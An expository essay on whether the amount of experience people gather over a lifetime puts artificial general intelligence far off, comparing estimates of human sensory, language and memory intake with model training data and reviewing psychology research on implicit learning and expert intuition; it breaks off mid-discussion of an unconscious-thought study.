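# Does the breadth of human lifetime learning put artificial general intelligence far off?

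## What is the argument that lifetime learning puts AGI far off?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called AGI timelines, range from a few years to many decades. One argument for a late date starts from how much life experience people need to become ordinarily competent.

A manager may hear in a weekly status meeting that everything is on schedule and still leave fairly sure that the project will slip by a month. If someone asked her why, she might mention that the test results came in late, but her judgement draws on much more than that, and she could write down only a little of it. She has worked on a dozen earlier projects, some of which failed, and has spent years learning what colleagues mean by "nearly done". She knows which supplier answers the phone and recognises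 the look of an engineer who hopes that nobody will ask a follow-up question. Her rough feel for how long things take goes back to school essays and kitchen renovations. All of this builds on what she learned about faces and voices as a small child.

The sceptical argument generalises from her case. It has no canonical statement, but the steps are roughly these:

1. Competent decisions draw on a very broad stock of experience.
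2. People acquire much of that stock unconsciously, and nobody records it.
3. A machine with equally general competence needs an equivalent stock.
4. No machine can get such a stock soon.

Therefore AGI is far off.

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about human psychology. Premise 3 extends the argument from people to machines. Premise 4 is a claim about engineering and data, and the word "soon" in it implies a timeframe. Someone could accept premises 1 and 2 and still expect AGI within a few years.

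### What counts as AGI

How much a machine needs to qualify as AGI depends on how the term is defined. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults that definition for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion, and also presents one that the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019. Chollet measures intelligence by skill-acquisition efficiency, roughly how well a system turns limited experience into new skill. A machine could meet Hassabis's definition however it gained its abilities, whereas Chollet's is mainly about how it gained them.

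*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make the term measurable by defining AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten abilities drawn from the theory behind human intelligence tests, each worth 10% of the score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% overall and 0% on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things. The test leaves out motor skills and touch. It also leaves out specialised job know-how, which was much of what the manager was using. A system could therefore score 100% and still misjudge schedules in her firm until it had worked there for a while, as a clever new hire might.

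Hugh-Jones (2025), in *Training AI will take longer than you think*, a post in his newsletter Wyclif's Dust, similarly distinguishes "cognitive AGI", which reasons and learns as well as a person, from "economic AGI", which does every job as well as a person. The lifetime-learning argument applies much more strongly to economic AGI.

These differences can change whether a system counts as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a performance-based definition. It failed under definitions based on mental testing or learning efficiency, and the result under an economic definition was indeterminate without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author did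 all the scoring, so the individual results deserve modest weight. Still, two people can disagree about when AGI will arrive even if they agree about what actual machines can do.

### How a language model learns

Most of the debate concerns large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these models learn from examples, whereas ordinary software follows hand-written instructions. A model is a network of simple units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The weights store what the model has learned. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts them to improve its performance.

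In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads an enormous body of text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, explains that such a model writes by assigning a probability to every token that could come next, picking one from that distribution, adding it to the text and predicting again.

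Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Hugh-Jones explains that pretraining rewards "4" after "2 + 2 =" because many people on the internet have written that, while reinforcement learning rewards it because it is correct. If the model never succeeds, training has no successful attempts to make more likely. So companies also need human experts in many fields to supply worked examples, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice. The student has greater sample efficiency, the standard term for how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

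After release, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that human experts have to do the learning for them by assembling new data and building a new model. That is right about the weights, but it understates what happens within a task, where a model can use any documents, examples and corrections available to it. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effect ends with the session unless some software saves notes. Continual learning, which the manager does every week without noticing, is learning that lasts.

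### Volume, tacit knowledge and efficiency

Sceptics fill in the numbered premises quite differently.

In the volume version of the argument, people take in more data than models do. LeCun is its best-known advocate. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports his favourite comparison, that a four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through sight alone as all the text on the internet. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that most of what people know comes from observing the world and interacting with it, not from language. Fridman objected that text is already compressed, so a byte of it may carry far more information than a byte of vision. LeCun replied that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, possibly a simulated one, and that any such environment is much richer than language can express. His premise 4 is therefore only that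 a machine cannot get what it lacks from text. He has since left Meta to found AMI, which builds models meant to understand the physical world, betting that machines can get what they lack from another source.

The tacit version of the argument is about knowledge that nobody wrote down. Hugh-Jones thinks that neural networks are probably adequate for anything people can do, but that training them is the hard part. Much skill is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words (he takes the idea from Michael Polanyi), and a lot of it probably never reaches text. A book can hold information about plumbing or actuarial science, but training to become a plumber has little in common with training to become an actuary. This version depends mostly on premise 2 and very little on the quantity of experience.

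In the efficiency version, people have a way of learning that machines lack. Patel estimates that a frontier model takes in close to a million times as much language data as a young adult. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum essay first published as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", bases a forecast on the same kind of gap. It argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little data, so no collection of skills that a machine acquired slowly qualifies, however large. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The author puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. This version differs somewhat from the numbered argument, because premise 3 is now that a machine must learn as fast as a person does, and the manager's history is now evidence of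 how little experience she needed.

So the volume and efficiency versions of the argument conflict. If people need little data, then the amount of experience they have is not what machines lack. LeCun has made both claims in a single post, which D'Cruze (2023) quotes in *'Humans get a lot smarter than that'*. He says that people outdo language models with "comparatively little training data", but also that a two-year-old has seen more data than is used to train a language model.

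The two comparisons can both be right, because one counts words and the other counts bytes of vision. Perhaps children need few words because they have seen so much. The psychologist Frank (2023) lists grounding in several senses as one of several possible explanations for the gap in language data, along with the concepts children already have and the social, interactive way they encounter language. Patel doubts that sensory data explains much, since blind and deaf people miss a great deal of it but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Whoever is right, a sceptic cannot count the two comparisons as independent reasons to expect AGI late, because the more of the gap vision explains, the less remarkable human efficiency looks. The comparisons also suggest different remedies. Machines need richer data if what they lack is experience, but a better learning algorithm if people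 really do learn from very little.

### Does a machine need the same experience?

The general reply to the argument is that premise 3 confuses a competence with the way people acquire it. The manager learned to spot a late project by living through late projects because she had no better option. Suppose a firm kept the task logs and delivery dates of ten thousand projects and trained a model on them. The model might predict a delay from a pattern in the logs that no manager has noticed, even if it couldn't recognize an embarrassed engineer. If AGI means doing the work, it doesn't matter how the manager learned to do it. But the reply shows only that an *equivalent* stock may be unnecessary, not that an adequate substitute exists for every job or that anyone can collect it. A model that relies on the logs could also fail badly when the firm changes how it keeps them. And the reply won't persuade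 anyone who accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence, which includes how a skill is acquired.

Alan Turing (1950) wanted a computer that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he doubted that this would take more than 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He estimated that sixty people working at his own pace, about a thousand digits of program a day, might write the program in fifty years, but he wanted a faster method. He thought an adult mind came from its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He therefore suggested programming a child's mind, which might contain rather little mechanism, and then teaching it.

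Turing assumed, as a first approximation, that educating the "child machine" would take about as much work as educating a human child, which is close to premise 3. But he did not think the machine needed the same kind of experience as a child. It would have no legs and might have no eyes, which did not worry him much, because Helen Keller's example showed that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He also guessed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions and only a very small fraction for the higher types of thinking, which is in some tension with the volume version.

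Turing's remarks on teaching methods have held up well. He observed that a pupil who receives only rewards and punishments cannot take in more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the teacher needs some other channel, such as a language. Dupoux and colleagues still describe learning from action as "notoriously sample-inefficient", and pretraining on text looks a lot like that other channel. Turing's guess about the amount of schooling has held up less well, since on Patel's figures models read vastly more than any child does.

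### Three meanings of "barrier"

People who call lifetime learning a barrier to AGI may still disagree about most other things, because they use "barrier" in at least three senses.

Some people who make this argument think present methods cannot overcome slow learning. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that no feasible increase in data or computing power will make up for it, so AGI has to wait for new ideas. The essay allows that researchers will eventually solve such problems. LeCun says much the same about language models in particular.

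Others argue that present methods work, but that the breadth of human learning will delay AGI because developers have to apply those methods to one field after another. Hugh-Jones expects "a slow grind" rather than a single breakthrough that lets machines do the work of every profession at once.

The barrier may also be only financial. Patel grants that training a model for office work is far less efficient than training a person, but suggests this may not matter, because a company can spread the expense of training a model over billions of sessions, while a person can work on only one project at a time. He does not think this settles the question for jobs where unfamiliar problems keep coming up.

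Each sense affects the timeline differently. If present methods cannot get past the barrier, the date depends on a discovery that might come next year or in forty years. A delay pushes the date back by however long the remaining fields take. A cost pushes it back only if nobody is willing to pay or if raising the money takes time. The same shortage can be a barrier, a delay or a cost, depending on the circumstances. In the manager's case, missing data is a cost if firms will sell their project records, and a delay if someone must first spend several years recording projects from start to finish. It is a barrier to present methods only if no obtainable quantity of records would teach a model to judge a project as well as she does.

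## How much does a person take in over a lifetime, compared with a model's training?

If machines lack the amount of experience that people have, we should be able to say how much that is. Published estimates range from 1.5 megabytes to 1,000 terabytes, a difference of nearly a billionfold, mainly because researchers have counted different things: the words a person hears and reads, the signals that leave the eyes, the information that shows up in behaviour, and what the person remembers afterwards.

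### Words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Sixteen waking hours a day for 18 years is about 105,000 hours, which gives 210 million words, and he rounds this to 200 million. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The difference between a word and a token is too small to matter here. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human total and 200 trillion is a million times, so his "close to a million fold" fits only the upper part of his range.

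Measured rates for young children are somewhat lower. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) uses a rate of 1,537 words an hour, taken from transcribed recordings of 42 children. With 12 waking hours a day, that is about 561,000 words a month, or 121 million by age 18 if the rate never changed. A child one standard deviation above the median hears 1.71 times as many words as the median child, who hears 1.71 times as many as a child one standard deviation below, so two fairly ordinary children can differ by almost a factor of three.

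Other estimates fall on both sides of Patel's. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) gives about 13,000 words a day, or 19 million in the first four years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, gives 2 to 7 million words a year. These two estimates are not independent, since both rely on the same 2017 study. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older assumption of 30,000 words a day, which comes to almost exactly Patel's total by age 18. At that rate, hearing the 9 trillion tokens used to train one of Meta's small Llama models would take 821,250 years. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites 350 million words by college age, and Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit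 in a Multimodal Model?*, give a range of 30 million to 400 million by age 20.

Despite this uncertainty, models take in far more language than people do. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens takes in 25,000 times as much as even a person who reaches 400 million words. The ratio is harder to interpret because, as *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* points out, people encounter language in a rich context, while models get only the raw text.

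### What reaches the eyes

*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes LeCun's 2024 calculation comparing the visual data a young child receives with the text used to train a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. If the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's visual cortex. LeCun put the training text at 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. By this estimate, the child has received about 50 times as much data as the model. The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024) reported the same ratio from a talk LeCun gave in London that April.

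By 2026 LeCun no longer estimated that the child took in more data. In the Paris talk that The Next Web covered, he put all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and a four-year-old's visual intake at about the same. His earlier estimates had differed by a factor of 50, but he had since cut the child's total by a factor of ten and raised the text's by a factor of five. Spread over 16,000 hours, 10¹⁴ bytes is a little under 2 megabytes a second, so in effect he had cut his estimate of the optic nerve's capacity to a tenth. The increase in text is harder to explain, because his estimate of the time needed to read it rose only from 170,000 to 400,000 years, less than two and a half times. Part of the increase may come from counting more bytes per token.

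The lower figure for the eye is probably the better one. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate the most that the optic nerve can carry. Each eye sends about a million fibres to the brain, strong stimulation can make them fire 50 times a second, and each spike carries about 2 bits. That makes 100 megabits a second per eye, or 25 megabytes a second for both eyes, close to LeCun's 2024 figure. But eyes do not work at this maximum all day. Xie and Alanwar describe recordings from guinea pig retinas which, scaled up to the human eye, suggest about 10 megabits a second, or 2.5 megabytes a second for both eyes. Counting instead at the light-sensitive cone cells, where Zheng and Meister estimate 1.6 gigabits a second per eye, would put the four-year-old's total above 10¹⁶ bytes. The highest of these totals is more than a hundred times the lowest, although the child's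 experience is the same in each case.

A more serious problem, as Fridman's objection suggested, is that bytes of vision and bytes of text are not comparable. If a child stares at a wall for a minute, about 100 megabytes pass along the optic nerve at LeCun's lower rate, but almost all of it is predictable from the first second. In plain text, 100 megabytes would hold about 20 million words, roughly what a child hears in four years. LeCun agrees that video is redundant, though he thinks it also contains a lot of information about how the world works. Text is redundant too. Zheng and Meister estimate that English carries about 1 bit of information per character, while a computer normally uses 8 bits to store one.

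So a fair comparison would first compress both the visual data and the text, but nobody knows how far four years of seeing would compress. That depends on what information one is willing to lose. Xie and Alanwar cite a language model that shrinks image patches to 43% of their size, and a method that rebuilds a realistic picture from a caption and a rough outline at 0.003 bits per pixel, compared with 24 for an uncompressed photograph. AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Zheng and Meister use as an example, reduces a picture of 1.2 million bits to one of a thousand categories, which is 10 bits. The discarded information is unnecessary for naming the object, but not for picking it up. If vision compresses a hundred times better than text, the amounts in LeCun's comparison are no longer equal, and the model has taken in a hundred times more than the child.

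Patel also tries to include the senses and, without giving a derivation, estimates tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, or roughly 30 to several hundred per waking second. LeCun's lower rate, at two bytes a token, would be about a million tokens a second. The two estimates for the same 18 years differ by a factor of thousands, which suggests that the true amount is poorly known.

### What people use and what they keep

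Zheng and Meister estimate that people can act on about 10 bits of information a second. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second, and at 1 bit per character that is 10 bits a second. They don't count how hard she strikes the keys, because it makes no difference to the task. Finger movement doesn't seem to set the limit, since the rate is similar when people only take in information. Before solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, a record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds and took in the 65 bits that describe its scrambled state, or about 12 bits a second. Across the tasks they review, the rate ranges from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30 or more for reading, so 10 is only a rough centre.

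Eighteen years of waking life is about 380 million seconds, so at 10 bits a second the total is 3.8 billion bits, or just under half a gigabyte. Zheng and Meister calculate that even someone who learned at this rate for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. But this is a different quantity from LeCun's. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the 10-bit rate measures how quickly a person determines the outcome of a task, given a set of possible actions. It leaves out anything that enters the brain without affecting the task.

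Memory can be measured more directly. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that an adult remembers around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, explains one of the methods. In the experiments Landauer analysed, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then minutes or days later took tests that could detect even a vague memory. Often, people who had never seen the material took the same tests, to show how much could be guessed. Dividing the amount remembered by the study time gave about 2 bits a second, whatever the material. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure how people learn physical skills such as riding a bicycle. Hunter disputed the estimate in 1988, and Landauer replied that he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying capacities.

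Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, considered only what an adult knows about a language. They assumed 40,000 words and idioms, and treated each meaning as a position on 300 separate scales at 1 bit per scale, which makes 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits and their frequencies add 80,000. Grammar adds only about 700 bits. The total is about 12.5 million bits, with bounds of 0.8 million and 41 million. To reach that total in 18 years, a learner would have to retain nearly 2,000 bits a day.

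They list several kinds of knowledge they could not estimate, including what people mean in context and how particular people talk. For example, a manager uses both to understand what her colleagues mean by "nearly done".

| What is counted | Period | Estimate | In bytes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read | Birth to adulthood | 200 million words | About 1 GB as plain text | *The data black hole at the center of AI* |
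| Signals from the eyes, 2024 version | Birth to age 4 | 20 MB a second | 1,000 TB | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Signals from the eyes, 2026 version | Birth to age 4 | About 2 MB a second, inferred from the total | 100 TB | The Next Web |
| Information used in behaviour | Waking hours to age 18 | 3.8 billion bits | About 0.5 GB | Calculated from Zheng and Meister |
| Everything remembered | Adult lifetime | About 1 billion bits | 125 MB | Landauer |
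| Knowledge of one language | Birth to age 18 | 12.5 million bits | 1.5 MB | Mollica and Piantadosi |
| Training text of a frontier model | One model | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | 20 TB or more, at 2 bytes a token | *The data black hole at the center of AI* |

### Why the totals disagree

Much of the gap between the rows arises because some measure what a person takes in and others measure what a person keeps. At 1 bit per character, 200 million words contain about a billion bits. Someone who learns a language from them keeps about 12.5 million bits of knowledge about it, or one bit in 80. People discard a far larger share of what they see. At 2 megabytes a second, an 18-year-old's eyes have sent about 760 terabytes to the brain, roughly six million times what Landauer thinks an adult remembers.

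The low estimates draw on typing speeds and memory contests, which measure what people do deliberately, and a memory test can miss knowledge that shows up only in action. This weakness matters particularly for the sceptical argument, because premise 2 is that people acquire much of their experience unconsciously. Xie and Alanwar report a similar objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept the limit of 10 bits a second for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement.

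Zheng and Meister anticipated the objection as it applies to learning. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. A kitten that had learned this pattern perfectly would know that edges fall within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, which is only about 2 bits of information (log₂(180/40)). They argue that other regularities in what animals see also take few bits to describe, and that nobody has made a convincing proposal for how unconscious learning could store much more.

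This seems right for the angles of edges but proves little about the manager. Someone who has learned how a dozen colleagues behave under pressure has learned separate facts about each of them, which do not reduce to one simple distribution. Zheng and Meister's upper bound for the brain's connections, about 50 terabytes, is large enough to hold a great deal of unconscious knowledge, if that much exists. The low estimates are good evidence about deliberate learning but fairly weak evidence about other kinds.

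Even if they are roughly right, the "equivalent stock" in premise 3 could mean two very different quantities. If it means what a person ends up knowing, it would be a few hundred megabytes, and Patel describes frontier models as terabytes in size, so storage would not be an obstacle. A developer would still have to find out what those megabytes contain, and nobody has a list of what people know tacitly. If the stock means everything that passed through the person's senses, it is enormous, but then the sceptic has to show that the volume of input contributed to what the person learned.

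### People born blind or deaf

People who have always lacked a sense offer a test of whether the amount of sensory input matters for learning. Xie and Alanwar reproduce the best available figures for all five senses, which date from the 1980s: 10 million bits a second for vision, 1 million for touch, 100,000 each for hearing and smell, and 1,000 for taste. These numbers are rough, and no modern estimate exists for touch as a whole. If they are right, a person born blind misses about 90% of the usual sensory input, and a person born deaf misses less than 1%.

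Patel says that blindness from birth is not devastating, though he cites no studies. It should be if general intelligence came from the volume of what a person takes in. The research that Xie and Alanwar review is narrower but supports his view. People born blind largely agree with sighted people about the shape, texture and size of animals, which they have learned about through language. The two groups differ most on colour, but blind people understand just as well why objects have the colours they do. This is some of the best evidence against the volume explanation, because even knowledge of how things look mostly develops without sight.

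A defender of the volume version can reply that blind people still have touch and action. At a million bits a second, touch would supply about 7 terabytes over the 16,000 hours to age four, which is still a lot of data. A blind child can also drop a cup, hear it break and try again with a softer one. One sense can partly replace another. For example, blind volunteers learned to see through a camera whose image a device projected onto the skin of their backs. Helen Keller, Turing's example, learned language through her hand. The evidence therefore shows that people do not need vision in particular, but not that a system with no body could do without sensory experience altogether.

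Patel argues that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, and that this is still enough for full general intelligence. He gives no count, and because signing is also language, a deaf child in a family that signs may receive plenty of it. He also leaves out deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign, who can go for years without full access to any language.

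The history of Nicaraguan Sign Language, as Xie and Alanwar summarise it, suggests that growing up without a fully developed language can make it harder to understand what other people believe. Deaf children who came together at a newly expanded school had only the improvised signs they used at home. Within two cohorts they had turned these into a structured language, and the innovations came from children who had joined before about age ten. Adults who had learned only the early form of the language as children did worse on false-belief tasks, which test whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. Some of this deficit seems reversible, since learners improved on these tasks as they acquired more words for mental states. Still, the manager relies heavily on this ability in her status meeting, where she has to guess what other people wrongly believe.

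Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still do algebra and reason about other people's minds. But they had used language for decades before the injury, so their cases do not show that a child could develop the same abilities without language.

Speech carries only about 39 bits a second, a tiny fraction of what the eyes deliver. Yet poor access to language in childhood seems to harm reasoning about other people more than lifelong blindness harms knowledge of the visible world. The studies measured different abilities, so the comparison is loose, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that the number of bytes is what matters. A sceptic could better defend premise 3 by arguing that machines lack particular kinds of experience, such as acting on objects and dealing with people who respond.

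## How much do people's decisions depend on broad experience they cannot report?

By adulthood, a manager's eyes have sent her brain hundreds of terabytes of data, but she may not use much of it when she judges that a project will be late. The sceptical argument depends on her drawing on very broad experience (premise 1), much of it acquired unconsciously and never recorded (premise 2). Psychologists have studied both questions for more than half a century, and some of their best-known evidence has held up badly.

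### Learning without trying

Most research on unconscious learning traces back to an experiment by Arthur Reber. In *Implicit learning of artificial grammars* (1967), he asked students to memorise strings of letters that looked arbitrary but followed an artificial grammar, a small set of rules for which letters could follow which. He then told the students that rules existed, without saying what they were, and had them sort new strings by whether they obeyed the rules. They got about 79% right, where guessing would give 50%. *Cross-situational word learning is both implicit and strategic* notes that people in such experiments mostly cannot list the rules afterwards.

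Reber concluded that the students had absorbed the grammar without knowing it, but they may only have remembered which letters tended to appear together. Suppose that T often follows V in the strings and X never does. Someone who remembers seeing VT a lot will reject a string that contains VX, and will usually be right. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested this by giving some people only pairs of letters to study. These people judged new strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole ones. Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements of isolated parts of strings were enough to account for how well they classified whole strings, although people did not volunteer this knowledge when asked for a free description. So Reber's students may have failed to state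 the rules because they had learned only fragments, which they might have recognised if he had shown them.

Still, some of the knowledge does seem to be unconscious. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, cites an experiment in which ten people who said they were literally guessing classified 65% of strings correctly, though individual scores varied widely. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* describes a test in which people had to pick the item that *broke* the pattern of those they had studied. They were quite likely to pick the one that followed it, a mistake that somebody who consciously knew the pattern would not have made.

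However, awareness goes with better performance. In *A Single Paradigm for Implicit and Statistical Learning*, 14 people learned parts of a made-up language without being told to look for its grammatical words. The seven who noticed how these words worked judged 80% of trials correctly, and the seven who did not judged 66% correctly. Chance was again 50%, so by this measure the unaware group had learned about half as much. Noticing a pattern may help people learn it, or people who have learned more may be more likely to notice it.

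Knowledge that people cannot report is hard to test. Jenkins, de Graaf and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing serial recall as a measure of artificial grammar learning*, point out that deciding whether a string is "grammatical" requires explicit reflection, which is an odd way to measure knowledge that people supposedly cannot reflect on. *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* reports three experiments that instead tested whether people respond faster when a sequence follows the rules, and none of them showed any learning of the grammar.

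Infants avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody thinks that an eight-month-old is studying for a test. Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, wanted to know how infants find the words in continuous speech, which has no reliable pauses between them. One clue is the transitional probability from one syllable to the next:

P(Y | X) = frequency of X followed by Y ÷ frequency of X

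In the phrase "pretty baby", "ty" follows "pre" much more reliably than "ba" follows "ty", because many other words can follow "pretty". The researchers had a speech synthesiser repeat four nonsense words, such as "bidaku", in random order for two minutes, in a monotone and without gaps. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, but the last syllable of a word could be followed by any of three, each with a probability of one in three. Afterwards, the researchers played 24 infants the words and also "part-words", which joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. The infants listened for an average of 7.60 seconds to the part-words and 6.77 seconds to the words, which suggests that the part-words seemed newer to them even though they had heard both.

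The difference between two groups of nonsense syllables was only a fraction of a second, but Aslin (2017), in *Statistical learning*, counts dozens of confirmations of the finding with other senses, other kinds of material and other species. People clearly learn some regularities from mere exposure, with no instruction or feedback. But an infant who knows where a word ends isn't yet making a difficult decision, and research on unconscious learning has rarely gone far beyond patterns of this sort.

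### What experts recognise

Studies of experts come closer to the manager's kind of judgement. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed chess positions to a master, a strong club player and a beginner for five seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. On positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were on random squares, the master did no better than the others, so he did not have an unusually good general memory. He recognised familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and recalled each group as a unit. More than three quarters of his chunks were of three kinds, such as a castled king with its pawns.

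The original experiment tested only one master, and Simon himself later described it, in a paper with Fernand Gobet, as little more than exploratory. For that paper, *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), they tested 26 players on a computer. Masters recalled 92% of the pieces in real positions, the next group 57% and the weakest 32%. With random positions the figures were 19%, 14% and 12%. The masters' small advantage with random positions was not statistically significant in this experiment, but Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, concluded that it is real. The original finding was therefore slightly overstated, but most of a master's advantage does depend on the pieces being arranged as they might be in a real game.

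A master needs a large stock of these patterns. An early computer simulation of chess memory suggested between 10,000 and 100,000 chunks, a range that writers often simplify to 50,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that 2,500 might be enough if players could recognise a pattern anywhere on the board. Gobet and Simon reply that players remember positions less well when an experimenter mirrors or shifts them, which suggests that a master stores the same pattern separately for different places. If they are right, a master needs tens of thousands of patterns, which takes a great deal of experience, though only of chess.

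When masters describe a position, they talk about the opening or the main strategic plans and almost never mention chunks. Gobet and the chess psychologist Adriaan de Groot offered two explanations, that masters are not conscious of the chunks because they are so obvious to them, and that masters have no words for many of them. Only the first explanation makes the knowledge unconscious, and even then masters may have acquired it consciously. Chase and Simon think that fast, unconscious perception replaces what was once slow, conscious reasoning, and chess players spend years studying recorded games. Chess therefore supports the idea that experts use knowledge they do not report, but it is a poor example of people acquiring knowledge unconsciously, and a worse one of experience that nobody records.

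Fire commanders are more like the manager. They learn much of their job at fires, and their mistakes can kill people. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who had served 23 years on average, about 32 difficult incidents, and identified 156 points at which an officer could have acted differently. At 127 of these points, the officer recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew and responded in the usual way, without considering an alternative. Officers weighed options against each other at only 18 points and had to invent a response at the remaining 11. Nearly half of the 18 came from one fire at an oil pumping station, which was outside the officers' experience and took a week to contain. Klein and his colleagues called the usual process recognition-primed decision making.

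In one incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the heart of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense". The researchers thought he was alarmed because the heat, noise and effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do in a house fire.

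This case illustrates premise 2 very well, but it has limits as evidence. The officers chose memorable incidents and described them afterwards, in some cases more than five years later. The interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives that made something count as a decision. They did not formally check whether different coders would classify decisions the same way, or study whether the decisions were correct. An officer has less reason to mention a sixth sense that led him to evacuate a house that didn't collapse. The officer in this case could not explain his alarm at the time, but the interviewers reconstructed a plausible explanation from what he told them, so he was able to report the relevant cues.

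### Do people know more than they say?

For a while the best evidence for unconscious influence on decisions came from a card game. In *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997) gave players four decks and a loan of $2,000 in play money. Two of the decks paid $100 a card, but their penalties were so large that a player lost a net $250 over ten cards. The other two paid $50 a card but had smaller penalties, so a player gained a net $250 over ten cards. The researchers measured how much the players' skin sweated, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what they knew and felt about it.

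The ten healthy players began to sweat when they were about to choose from a bad deck, and began to favour the good decks, before they could say which decks were bad. Three of them never worked out an explanation but still chose well. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, did not sweat in advance and kept choosing badly, even though some eventually understood the game. Bechara and his colleagues inferred that unconscious bodily signals guide people towards good choices before conscious knowledge does.

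Maia and McClelland (2004) thought the questions had been too vague. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, they had people play the same game but asked them to rate each deck, to estimate what it would win or lose on average, and to say which deck they would keep if they could have only one. When players chose well, they could nearly always report knowledge that justified the choice. Bechara and his colleagues replied in 2005 that their theory concerns the role of emotion in decisions and does not require players to be ignorant of what they are doing. That reply may save the theory, but it drops the claim that players are ignorant, which premise 2 needs.

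A manager who mentions only the late test results when asked why she made a decision might have much more to say if asked how often the supplier has delivered on time, or what happened the last time the team said "nearly done". However, detailed questions can also prompt people to work out something they would otherwise have left vague.

*On making the right choice* (Dijksterhuis et al., 2006) made the bolder claim that people can decide better when they don't think consciously. Participants learned either four or twelve facts about each of four imaginary cars, then spent four minutes either thinking about the cars or solving anagrams. Those who thought about the cars did better with four facts, but those who solved anagrams picked the best car more often with twelve. The paper's explanation was that conscious attention can handle only a few considerations, whereas unconscious thought can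 combine many. This would support the sceptical argument, since lifetime experience supplies many considerations.

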